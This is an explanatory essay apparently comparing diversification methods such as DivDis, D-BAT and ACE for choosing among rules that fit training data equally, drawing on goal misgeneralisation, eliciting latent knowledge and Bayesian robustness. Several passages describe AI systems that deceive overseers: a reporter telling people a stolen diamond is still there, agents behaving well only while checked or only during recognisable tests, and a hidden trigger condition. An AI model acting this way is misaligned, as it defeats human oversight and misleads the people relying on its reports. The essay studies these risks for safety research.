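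*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives more direct evidence about hypotheses. Twelve models proposed hypotheses for the same scientific papers, and the proposals from different models converged. Differences in length did not explain the similarity. Adding models may still help, but ten models shouldn't count as ten independent sources of hypotheses.

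### Auditing the list

Hypotheses written in words or formulas have an advantage over trained heads because a person can read them and notice which kinds are missing. For example, the person can ask for longer formulas if every proposed one has three operators or fewer, or for explanations about the animal if every explanation of an animal classifier's failure is about the background.

A complete list makes the check much stronger. *HypoSpace* includes a case based on real measurements of how yeast cells fare when biologists disable one or two of six genes. A program listed every logical hypothesis that fit the measurements. GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered the whole list, while Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama proposed no valid hypotheses. The scores are all multiples of one seventh, so the list probably had only seven entries. The researchers could also count how many hypotheses each measurement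 ruled out. The most useful measurement came from disabling two genes that yeast can survive losing separately but not together.

Without a list, the model's own account is a poor guide to what it has missed. On a gene task with 40 valid formulas, GPT-4o found only nine, but its explanation indicated that it had covered all the possibilities. Repeated sampling is a better guide, because the share of proposals that have appeared exactly once roughly estimates the chance that the next one will be new. In the example with 10 favoured hypotheses, this estimate would correctly be about 1%. But it wouldn't show whether ten hypotheses or ten million share that 1%, or whether the model gives the true one any probability.

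A complete list is also limited to hypotheses that can be expressed in the language someone chose for it. The researchers first reduced measurements of yeast growth to two outcomes, living or dying, and the yeast list contains logical formulas about those outcomes. The list would omit an explanation that depends on how much a cell's growth slows, and the audit would not count that omission as a failure.

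## What if the hypotheses concern what an AI system is aiming at?

The hypotheses can also concern what an AI system is trying to achieve. A system's behaviour in training may fit both the aim its developers intended and some other aim, and the difference may appear only under new conditions. If the system then pursues the unintended aim, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

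*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent like this may still avoid obstacles competently while heading for the wrong place. This is more worrying than a mislabelled cow, because a capable system can pursue the wrong aim effectively.

Reading the training data may not reveal the problem either. Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2026 interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on harmless-looking facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model identified as him.

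### Choosing a better prior

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Better Priors as a Safety Problem* (2020) that a network's prior is itself a safety problem. The Alignment Newsletter summarised the essay and its sequel, *Learning the Prior*.

Christiano starts from universal priors, which give some weight to every pattern that a computer could generate. A prior $P$ is universal if, for any other computable prior $Q$, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

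$$P(x) > c\,Q(x)$$

for every sequence of observations $x$. If $c$ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, then $P$ can never fall more than 1,000 bits behind $Q$ in predicting the data, however long the sequence. With enough data, the choice of universal prior therefore matters little. With limited data, 1,000 bits can easily keep a bad rule ahead of a good one.

He then argues that a poor universal prior may favour programs that contain a better prior. His example is a programming language that requires typing every character ten times. Suppose an interpreter for a normal language takes 900 characters to write in this one. A program of $L$ characters in the normal language then takes $10L$ characters to write directly, or $900 + L$ with the interpreter, so using the interpreter is shorter when $L > 100$.

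Christiano expects the better prior inside a learned program to be an agent that reasons about the world in order to predict well. Agents with many different aims would have a reason to predict well while people can check their predictions. Once people can't, such an agent might do something they would regard as catastrophic. He also worries that networks may work better for agents with simple goals than for agents that must answer the harder questions people care about.

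He thinks it's unclear how serious these problems are in practice. *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, an unfinished review of five documents on the subject, describes the arguments as inconclusive and suggests that pretraining and then fine-tuning models may be a general way to control them.

Christiano's preferred remedy is to give the original system a prior good enough that no agent inside it could gain by using a different one. *Learning the Prior* proposes getting this from people. They would look for a text $Z$, containing background knowledge about the problem, that maximises

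$$\log P_H(Z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, Z)$$

where $P_H$ is a person's judgement of probability, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the training inputs and their labels. For the cow and camel photographs, one candidate text might explain that camels have humps and often live in deserts. Another might define a camel as any animal on sand. Both explain the labels, but a person would find the first far more plausible. The person would then use it to label photographs from the new conditions, and a network would learn to imitate those labels. The network's own bias would no longer have to bridge the gap between old and new conditions.

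For a hard problem, $Z$ would be too long for anyone to read, so people would need AI systems to help them judge it. The proposal also openly relies on a preference, and its success depends on people's considered judgements being better than the network's defaults.

### Armstrong's concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong took a different approach, which he calls concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes it as extending an AI's concepts sensibly to unfamiliar situations, for example, by deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Armstrong wanted a system to generate several extensions of its goal and ask a person which one was right.

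He and Rebecca Gorman founded the company Aligned AI to develop the idea. In *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, he called value extrapolation, the same idea applied to human values, necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. A reader objected that the announcement never explained what new development made success seem possible.

The company's first public test, HappyFaces, appeared in 2022 in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry "HAPPY" and the others always carry "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, with no information about which one a person wants.

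The benchmark varies the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled images on which word and expression conflict (one minus the spurious ratio). Aligned AI reported a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 0.903 for mix rates from 0% to 30%. Two classifiers that both read the word would average 0.75 on balanced test images, so these scores are less impressive than they look. They were also the company's own results for a method it had not yet published. Still, DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of about 50%, and doing well at 10% would be useful if most new cases follow the old pattern.

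One commenter thought the task resembled clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, match two of them to the labelled data, and try different labels for the other two. The commenter suggested that a system would need more than two classifiers to cover every possible split.

### What the CoinRun test found

A year later the company applied its method, now called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), to the coin problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, first trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels of a simple video game with the coin always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

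The ACE agent also explored 50 of the new levels without reward, saving images from its first 50 steps in each. From these images and the original training data, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures, each showing a situation that one function scored highly. The agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent, which needed no human choice because it maximised the average of the two functions.

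| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement. They are comparing gains over the random policy, which were 16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the ordinary agent. The ACE agent scored 12.57 points higher than the ordinary agent, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

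The ACE agent also had extra practice on the new levels. Giving an ordinary agent the same practice, with a reward for going right, would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. But practice probably doesn't explain all of it, because the ACE agent turned back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

The human choice supplied only one bit of information, but that bit was about the reward. Only the prudent agent did without it, by giving the two candidates equal weight. Press coverage, such as *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023), reported the company's claim of a breakthrough. A test with one game and two candidate aims was a reasonable demonstration, but far from the "full solution" of goal misgeneralisation that Armstrong and colleagues hoped it could become.

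### What became of the programme

The method was proprietary in 2023, but Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published its loss function in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and tested it against DivDis and D-BAT. Aligned AI partly funded the work, and the paper describes the algorithm as "patent pending".

The user gives ACE a lower bound on the mix rate. With 1,000 target images and a bound of 10%, ACE picks the 100 images on which the two heads are most likely to disagree. Half are those most likely to get "cow" from the first head and "camel" from the second, and half are the reverse. Training makes the heads more confident in those opposed answers and doesn't train them to disagree on the other 900 images.

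Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct rules achieve the lowest possible loss if the source pattern has no exceptions and the bound is no higher than the true mix rate. But other rules may achieve it too, so the heads may instead disagree because of unrelated features. The researchers acknowledge this as a fundamental limitation.

Across six datasets, ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true mix rate was 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% or more but poorly below that. Users can estimate a bound by raising it until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. However, the researchers used the true mix rates and test results to choose their threshold for a noticeable change, which they call "somewhat ad-hoc".

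ACE also steers the boundary between two labels towards regions that contain few examples. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie there too, which is an inductive bias. The assumption is plausible for cows and camels, since few animals fall between them, but it may be less reliable for concepts such as honesty, where borderline cases are common.

So the programme continued as a diversification method with published limits rather than as a nearly complete answer to alignment. The uses that Daniels and colleagues suggest for later work include monitoring AI systems that people don't trust.

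### Two reporters that agree in training

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a case where the choice of hypothesis matters a great deal. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the cameras will show, so it may well keep track of the diamond. A second component, the reporter, reads the first network's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter by labelling its answers in situations they understand.

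Let $T(x)$ be the true answer in situation $x$, as far as the network knows it, and let $H(x)$ be the answer a person would give after watching the camera footage. A truthful reporter gives $T(x)$, and a human-simulating reporter gives $H(x)$. If people label only situations in which they are right, both reporters fit every label. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the truthful reporter says the diamond is gone and the human-simulating reporter says it is still there.

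Suppose a developer applies diversification with a target set in which nobody is ever fooled. Then

$$T(x) = H(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the source data and the target set}$$

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE use only the reporters' answers on those examples, so replacing $T$ with $H$ leaves every loss unchanged. The two reporters are in the same equivalence class on the target set. If one head were truthful and the other simulated a person, the diversity term would penalize them as duplicates and push them to disagree in some other way.

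The developer could stage thefts designed to fool people. If 50 of 1,000 recordings show a successful trick, the reporters disagree on 5% of the recordings. ACE with a 5% bound suits this case well, but for recordings that aren't staged, the developer would have to estimate how often people are fooled without noticing.

Using only two heads is also risky, because there are more than two plausible reporters. One head might predict what a person would believe after watching the first camera, and the other what a person would believe after watching the second. The heads would disagree whenever a thief fooled only one camera, but both would be wrong when a thief fooled both. Which reporters training finds also depends on the network. If a viewer's beliefs are easier to read off the network's internal state than the diamond's location is, training may find several human simulators before it finds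 a reporter that gives the diamond's actual location.

Selection labels make matters worse if they come from people watching the footage. On the recordings where the reporters disagree, such a person's label is $H(x)$ by definition, so every label supports the human-simulating reporter. Active querying directs labellers to exactly these recordings, and collecting more labels there makes the wrong choice look more certain.

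Opening the vault would expose the reporter that relies on footage, but not one that predicts what a person would believe after opening it. That reporter would be right wherever the inspection works and wrong if a thief had left a convincing fake. For any check, some reporter predicts the outcome of the check rather than the truth, and only a case in which the check fails can distinguish that reporter from a truthful one. Better checks still help, since each one rules out some bad reporters and makes the remaining ones harder to fool.

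### An experiment on tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues ran the closest experimental test of this case. They used two existing datasets, one of them about a diamond in a vault, in which a model predicts whether an outcome is good. The measurements are always accurate in the labelled data, but about 10% of the apparently good outcomes in the unlabelled data are fake because an agent has tampered with the measurements. They scored each method by how well it ranked real good outcomes above fake ones.

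ACE came within 0.01 of the best existing method on the vault dataset, where a perfect ranking scores 1. On the dataset of generated stories, it clearly beat the simpler baselines but not the best method. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE. These results are encouraging because ACE and DivDis did not use some of the information available to the other methods. The language models were small, with about 350 million and one billion parameters.

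The researchers could choose a head without labels because, in these datasets, the agent never tampers when the outcome is truly good. Whenever the truth and the measurements disagree, the outcome is therefore bad, and the more sceptical head is right. This method avoids the problem of fooled labellers, but it relies on knowing how tampering works. A thief who sometimes hid the diamond from the cameras without removing it would break the rule. The target set also contained plenty of tampering for the heads to disagree about, which a developer can't assume will be true of other data.

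### Conditions that nobody can sample

Some hypotheses differ only on inputs that developers can't put in a target set. Suppose a system behaves as intended unless it reads the two prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. The system can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but its developers have no practical way to find the factors, so they can't construct this input. A rule with this exception and a rule without it therefore agree on every input the developers can collect.

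Less contrived conditions may be nearly as hard to sample. If a condition arises once in a million uses, a random sample of 100,000 records has about a 90% chance of not including it. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer can't risk a real catastrophe to find out what a system would do if it had the chance to cause one.

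Staged examples are the obvious substitute. *Broadening the training set for alignment* considers training systems on decisions such as whether to evade human control, but warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent reasoner. The system might learn only how to behave in staged situations.

Models can already tell tests from real use to some extent. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models distinguished test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that models have become more likely to make this distinction. A model that can make it could follow the rule "behave well during tests" instead of "behave well", though the ability doesn't show that the model has a hidden aim. A target set made only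 of recognisable tests puts these two rules in the same equivalence class. Records of ordinary use would be a better target set, although they too would rarely include the dangerous cases.

### Caution without choosing an aim

A defender of diversification can reply that people don't always need to know which hypothesis is right. If two reporters disagree about whether the diamond is still there, the system can stop and ask for an investigation. This is a strong reply to the problem of fooled labellers, because the disagreement is visible before anyone supplies a label.

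How the system combines the hypotheses does matter. The prudent agent in CoinRun averaged two rewards, which worked reasonably well because an agent can get the coin and then go right. In the vault, suppose honest guarding succeeds 40% of the time, satisfying both reporters when it succeeds and neither when it fails. A photograph in front of the camera always satisfies the human-simulating reporter and never the truthful one. With averaging, honest guarding gets 0.4 and the photograph gets 0.5, so the agent would choose the photograph. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, honest guarding still gets 0.4 and the photograph gets 0.

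Caution works only if at least one hypothesis disagrees with the others in the dangerous case. That hypothesis needn't be exactly right, since a reporter that is often wrong about other things can still flag a problem with a photograph. But agreement is reassuring only if the hypotheses cover the ways people might be fooled. Similarly, abstaining when rules disagree helps only if the learner has kept the right ones.

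The number of false alarms also has to be manageable. If the reporters disagree on 500 of 10,000 recordings and only 10 involve a real trick, 98% of investigations will find nothing. A guard could perhaps accept that, but people who face hundreds of false alarms may stop investigating them properly. ACE's lower bound can add to the false alarms, because a bound of 10% pushes the reporters to disagree on 10% of the target recordings even if tricks are much rarer.

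Finally, the system needs a safe way to wait, and the investigators need evidence that hasn't been corrupted by the trick. A vault can stay locked while someone inspects it, but a car on a motorway can't stop whenever two hypotheses disagree. Training gives the hypotheses no reason to disagree when the condition involving the prime factors is met, so there may be no alarm. Protection would then have to come from limits on what the system can do, whatever it is aiming at.

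## Are these assumptions easier to inspect than a single prior?

A single prior can be very easy to inspect. Ruggeri (2018), in *Bayesian Robustness*, describes a physician who thinks a patient has a 1% chance of having a disease. The available test is positive for 95% of people with the disease and for 10% of people without it. If the patient tests positive, the chance of disease becomes

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.99} \approx 8.8\%$$

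The physician can explain what the 1% means, give reasons for it and check how much it matters. For example, starting from 5% instead gives 33%.

Ordinary network training has no number like the physician's 1%, and nobody has written down its preference for some rules over others. People who say that diversification makes assumptions visible are comparing its five design choices with this unwritten preference, which is a much lower standard than a stated number.

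### Varying the prior

Statisticians use sensitivity analysis to measure how much an answer depends on its assumptions. James Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes its field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

Ruggeri retells Berger's 1985 example. Someone measures an unknown quantity with a typical error of 1. Before the measurement, an expert says the quantity is as likely to be above zero as below it, has a 50% chance of lying between −1 and 1, and is more likely to be near zero than far from it. Both a normal and a Cauchy distribution fit this description, but the Cauchy gives much more probability to extreme values. The table shows the estimate from each prior.

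| Measured value | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with the normal prior | 0.69 | 1.37 | 3.09 | 6.87 |
| Estimate with the Cauchy prior | 0.52 | 1.27 | 4.09 | 9.80 |

The choice hardly matters for small measurements, but for a measurement of 10 the estimates differ by almost 3. The expert said nothing about extreme values, so whoever picked the distribution made an assumption about them, perhaps without noticing. Even an explicit prior can therefore contain an assumption its author never considered, although trying one other prior is enough to reveal it.

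A statistician can also calculate the range of answers over a whole class of priors. In an example from Berger and O'Hagan, a measurement of 1.5 and a particular normal prior together give a 39% chance that the true value lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert is confident only about the prior probabilities of six intervals, such as 26% for the interval from 0 to 1. Priors that match those six probabilities give answers from 21% to 60%. If the prior must also have a single peak, the range narrows to between 32% and 45%, so it is worth asking the expert about the prior's shape.

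A developer can do something similar with diversification. They can change the target set, the network or another choice, run the method again and record which photographs get a different answer. If 95 of 100 photographs keep the same answer throughout, the answers for the other five depend on the choices.

Low sensitivity isn't always good, though. Owhadi and Scovel (2015) argue in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that learning and robustness partly conflict. In one example, a strong constraint on how probable the models make the data keeps the answers stable but prevents any learning. Relaxing the constraint allows learning, but small changes in the assumptions can then change the answers a lot. An ordinary network's answers are also insensitive to the target set, but only because training doesn't use one. A more useful test is whether a method finds a good rule under most reasonable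 choices.

### Choices that people can name

A developer could describe a whole diversification pipeline in one sentence: 1,000 unlabelled photographs from three zoos, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet labels, the DivDis measure, two heads, and 16 selection labels. A colleague could then object that zoo photographs rarely show sand, or ask what happens with three heads.

In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2015) want statisticians to leave a "paper trail" from outside information, through each decision about the analysis, to the conclusions, and to include a sensitivity analysis for any decision that could reasonably have gone another way. They think tuning parameters and the choice of data let different perspectives enter an analysis, and that people often favour default methods mainly because these let them avoid decisions that look subjective. Ordinary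 training is a good example of such a default. But Gelman and Hennig also credit Bayesian priors with making a researcher's viewpoint transparent, so their argument supports making assumptions explicit, whether they take the form of one prior or five design choices.

A more distinctive advantage is that DivDis turns an abstract question about priors into a short list of questions about disputed examples. A ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, and hardly anyone could say which probability distribution over them matches their beliefs, but most people can say what a photograph of a cow on sand shows.

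The list can also reveal a decision nobody knew they had to make. If most of the disputed photographs show llamas, the developer learns that the task description doesn't specify whether a llama counts as a camel. Experts asked for a prior might not have raised this, because they would have had to think of llamas themselves.

### Lists of readable models

Hypotheses can be inspected much more thoroughly when they are simple enough to read. Lee and colleagues describe their near-optimal set as an extension of the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given type that fit a dataset almost as well as the best one.

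*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with data on loan defaults. Seven kinds of model had accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, but they relied on different information. Scrambling one measure of revolving debt raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23% but did not affect an equally accurate additive model. Someone who had seen only the logistic regression might have concluded that this kind of debt was essential for predicting default.

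For some simple types of model, a program can list the whole set. TreeFARMS does this for small decision trees, which make predictions from a short series of yes-or-no questions. Rudin and colleagues show the 1,365 best trees for a dataset about whether people accused of crimes reoffend, using an interactive tool called TimberTrek. If an expert wants a tree in which a longer criminal record never lowers the predicted risk, a program can check every tree on the list. Rudin and colleagues observe that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they get, because they can see its flaws. With the full list, users can look for a better model without setting up a new optimisation problem for each objection.

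Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present a much faster method that finds almost all of the set. They score a tree by its errors plus a penalty γ for each leaf, which is an end point where the tree gives an answer. A tree is in the set if it is no deeper than a chosen limit and

$$\text{errors} + \gamma \times \text{leaves} \le (1+\varepsilon) \times \text{best score}$$

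With ε = 0, only the best trees remain. *REALITrees* (2026), which uses such sets to choose examples for a person to label, equates this case with Mitchell's version space, the set of rules that fit the labeled examples.

Suppose every camel in the source data stands on sand and every cow on grass. A tree that splits only on the hump has two leaves and no errors, so its score is 2γ. A tree that splits only on the sand has the same score. The rule "camel only if there is both a hump and sand" needs three leaves and scores 3γ, so it is in the set only if ε is at least 0.5.

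PRAXIS would leave this rule out even then. Once the tree has split on the hump, a split on sand would send all the remaining photographs down the same branch, and PRAXIS skips splits that leave a branch empty. For the same reason, it would omit the rule "camel if there is either a hump or sand". The list would contain the animal rule and the background rule but miss two other rules that fit equally well. Still, anyone can trace these omissions to a value of ε and a few lines of the algorithm, whereas it is much harder to explain why a neural network didn't learn a particular rule.

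Even for trees, trying a few models is a poor substitute for listing the whole set. With 20 yes-or-no features and four levels of questions, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. Heile and colleagues report that training one tree on each of many resampled copies of the data misses many members of the set. A developer who retrains a network with different seeds, or trains two DivDis heads, samples similarly from a far larger set.

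This approach doesn't extend to the networks that DivDis and D-BAT use. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), researchers can go through the set for simple types of model but have to sample from it for complex ones. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes finding every near-optimal neural network as computationally infeasible. Rudin and colleagues make their case mainly for noisy data in tables, where small readable models often do as well as large ones.

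A readable list also depends on choices it doesn't show. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) criticises much of the research for fixing the type of model and the dataset in advance, which leaves out decisions developers make while collecting and processing data. For example, the trees on the list can't use humps if the dataset has no column for them.

There is also little evidence here that experts choose well from such sets. The user evaluation in *VAR* (2025), a visual tool for comparing near-optimal models, involved five senior experts, which is enough to find problems with a tool but not to show that the chosen models work better in new conditions. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that equally accurate readable models can use a few features in complicated ways or many features in simple ways, so people may disagree about which is easiest to read.

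### What the names leave out

Replacing the word "prior" with five design choices may not help much by itself, because naming a choice doesn't necessarily explain it. Robert (2017), in *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, similarly doubts that Gelman and Hennig's new terms would make the subjective part of statistics clearer to everyday users.

The network is the clearest example. "A ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet labels" identifies it exactly, and anyone can download the same weights. But a reader can't tell from that description whether the network will find the animal rule before the background rule. In the comparison of ten networks, ImageNet accuracy predicted poorly how well diversification worked. The physician's 1%, by contrast, is a direct statement of belief about the patient.

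The heads are no easier to interpret than an ordinary network, so a developer with two heads has two opaque models to explain. Heat maps help only a little. Rudin and colleagues warn more generally that explanations added after training can misrepresent how a model works or omit too much to be useful.

The disputed examples are concrete, but they come only from the target set. *Data as a Lever* (2025) measures ambiguity as the share of test examples on which at least two near-optimal models conflict, and it separates the test examples from the training data that define the set of models. Ambiguity therefore depends on which examples are tested. Two heads might agree on every photograph from three zoos but disagree on half of the photographs from a desert. A developer who saw only the zoo photographs could wrongly conclude from this agreement that nothing remained undecided.

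The five choices also leave out details that may matter. DivDis scored 82.4% and 70.5% on Waterbirds-CC in runs that altered the images differently and used different copies of the dataset. A one-sentence description of the pipeline would probably have omitted both differences.

### Two networks and two target sets

Even a complete description is hard to judge if the effect of each choice depends on the others. Benoit and colleagues designed an experiment to show how strong this dependence can be. As in their test of agreement scores, the true rule sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five categories each.

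They compared ResNet18, which is designed for images, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network that isn't. For each network, they needed a spurious rule that it would tend to learn instead of the true one. They started with two rules from Atanov and colleagues, who had searched for labellings that networks learn consistently. One rule suited the MLP better and the other ResNet18, and both had higher agreement scores than the true rule.

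Benoit and colleagues then strengthened these preferences. They trained each network in the ordinary way on the source images and used its predictions on all the other images to update its spurious rule, so that the rule closely matched what ordinary training produced with that network.

The source data were about 12,000 images on which the true rule and both spurious rules agreed, so all three fit the labels equally well. Benoit and colleagues paired these images with two alternative target sets. In each set, one spurious rule was always wrong and the other was right half the time. They ran D-BAT with two hypotheses on about 24,000 unlabelled target images and tested it on held-out images with the same mixture as the target set.

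| Target set | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's rule always wrong, ResNet18's right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's rule always wrong, MLP's right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

A short calculation explains the pattern. D-BAT's first network learns its preferred spurious rule. Let $r$ be the spurious ratio of the target set for that rule. If the second hypothesis contradicts the first on every image, and there are only two labels, it is right exactly where the first is wrong:

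$$\text{accuracy of the second hypothesis} = 1 - r$$

This gives 100% when the spurious rule is always wrong and 50% when it is right half the time. The two low scores in the table are close to 50%, but the two high scores are noticeably below 100%.

The formula also shows that a developer can't judge whether a target set suits D-BAT without knowing which rule the first network will learn. The same images had a spurious ratio of 0 for one network and 0.5 for the other, because the two networks had learned different spurious rules.

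We also can't judge a network without considering the target set it is paired with. Averaged over the two target sets, the MLP scored 72.3% and ResNet18 scored 66.9%, a difference of about 5 points. But the two well-matched pairs of network and target set averaged 83.1% and the two badly matched pairs averaged 56.1%, a difference of 27 points.

This is a problem for sensitivity analyses that change one thing at a time. Suppose a developer starts with ResNet18 and the target set that suits the MLP, which gives 56.7% accuracy. Switching only the network to the MLP raises accuracy by 32.5 points, and switching only the target set raises it by 20.3. Each change alone is an improvement, but making both gives 55.4%, slightly worse than at the start.

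Testing every combination of design choices takes far more runs than changing one choice at a time. If each of the five choices has four options, changing one at a time takes 15 runs beyond the starting one, while testing every combination takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs in total.

Benoit and colleagues also mixed the two target sets in different proportions. Accuracy changed roughly linearly with the proportion, as the formula predicts. They then repeated the experiment with a vision transformer (ViT) in place of the MLP.

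| Target set | ViT | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT's rule always wrong | 76.4% | 58.1% |
| ResNet18's rule always wrong | 68.1% | 79.0% |

Again, which network did better depended on the target set, but the ViT lost only 8.3 points when the set didn't suit it, compared with 33.8 for the MLP.

These results show that the effect can happen, but not how often it does. Benoit and colleagues chose the images to produce it and compare their construction to an adversarial attack. They tested only D-BAT. They expect DivDis to behave similarly, but its measure and joint training of the heads make such an experiment hard to design. In ordinary data, two networks may well learn the same spurious rule, in which case one target set could suit both.

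### Many choices to adjust

A developer with many choices to make can keep changing them until a benchmark looks good. For example, someone who preferred the MLP could publish only the target set in the first row of the table, and someone who preferred ResNet18 could publish only the one in the second. Each could describe every setting accurately and still mislead readers about which network is better.

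This can happen without any wish to deceive. Gelman and Hennig warn that researchers who want to look objective may hide, even from themselves, how they searched through different analyses before settling on one.

The effect can be large even if the choices make no real difference. Ten networks, two diversity measures and five possible numbers of hypotheses give 100 pipelines. Suppose each has a true accuracy of 70% on the hardest group of birds, and a developer scores them all on the same 100 birds from that group. If the pipelines' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 81% on average, but the winner would score only about 70% on a new set of birds. Real pipelines tend to make some of the same errors, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

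Lee and colleagues have a partial answer for the two weights in the DivDis loss. They compared choosing settings by worst-group accuracy with choosing them by average accuracy, which doesn't require labeling each image's group.

| Method and dataset | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis, Waterbirds | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
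| DivDis, CelebA | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |

DivDis's worst-group accuracy depended much less on the choice of settings than Just Train Twice's did, which counts in its favour. On CelebA, however, its worst-group accuracy was far lower than that of a well-tuned rival.

Lee and colleagues go further and suggest that labelled source images are enough for choosing the weights, because source accuracy and worst-group accuracy rose and fell together on Waterbirds. However, some source images in Waterbirds show birds on the wrong background, so the bird rule has a higher source accuracy than the background rule. Waterbirds-CC has no such images, so researchers could still use source accuracy to rule out weights that stop the heads from fitting the data, but not to identify weights that lead to the bird rule.

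The usual protection is to fix the choices beforehand, or to report every combination tried and test the best one once on labelled images not used in the search. The method's label count should also include any target labels used for tuning. If a developer uses 500 labelled images to choose a network and 16 to choose a head, the method used 516 labels.

### Three tests

We can compare the choices by asking, for each one, whether the final rule depends on it less than it did with ordinary training, whether the person making it can explain what it means, and whether we would notice if it were a bad choice.

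| Choice | Less dependence than before? | Can the person say what it means? | Would a bad choice show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target set | No, ordinary training doesn't use one | Where the images come from, but not how often the spurious rule fails on them | Sometimes with D-BAT, less often with DivDis |
| Diversity measure | No, ordinary training doesn't use one | Yes, but not whether it suits the target set | Sometimes with D-BAT, less often with DivDis |
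| Network and pretraining | No on Waterbirds-CC | Its name, but not which rules it favours | Only with labelled target images |
| Number of hypotheses | No, but going from two to five usually changed little | Partly, since the number of useful rules is unknown | Near-copies show, but a missing rule doesn't |
| Selection labels | No, but the added dependence is intended | Usually | Random errors show more easily than shared ones |

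The column on dependence makes diversification look bad, partly because it lists only the method's own choices. Diversification does reduce dependence on which feature is simplest, at least on Waterbirds-CC.

On that dataset, the choice of network mattered more with D-BAT and DivDis than with ordinary training. Across the ten networks, worst-group accuracy ranged from 7.0% to 35.6% with ordinary training, from 8.6% to 67.7% with D-BAT and from 7.8% to 70.5% with DivDis. The range widened because some networks did much better, so this is no reason to return to ordinary training.

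The meaning of selection labels is the easiest to explain. A labeller who calls an animal a cow can point to its head and udder. The target set comes next, since a developer can describe where and when the photographs were taken. The network's meaning is the hardest to explain, even though its description is the most precise.

The two diversification methods differ in how easy it is to see a mismatch between the measure and the target set. When Benoit and colleagues trained small neural networks on the square of humps and greenness, D-BAT's second hypothesis got some of the labelled source data wrong at spurious ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, which don't suit D-BAT. A developer would see these errors without collecting new labels.

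Sequential DivDis produced no such warning sign. At a spurious ratio of 0, both parts of its loss look ideal for the line that mixes the two features, although that line is only 75% accurate.

The most general check is to label a random sample of target images and measure the final rule's accuracy. If the labels are right and the sample covers the conditions that matter, this can expose a bad network, target set or diversity measure, but it can't identify which one is causing the problem. An accuracy of 55% could mean the developer should replace the network or the target set, and the experiment with the MLP and ResNet18 shows that replacing both might not help.
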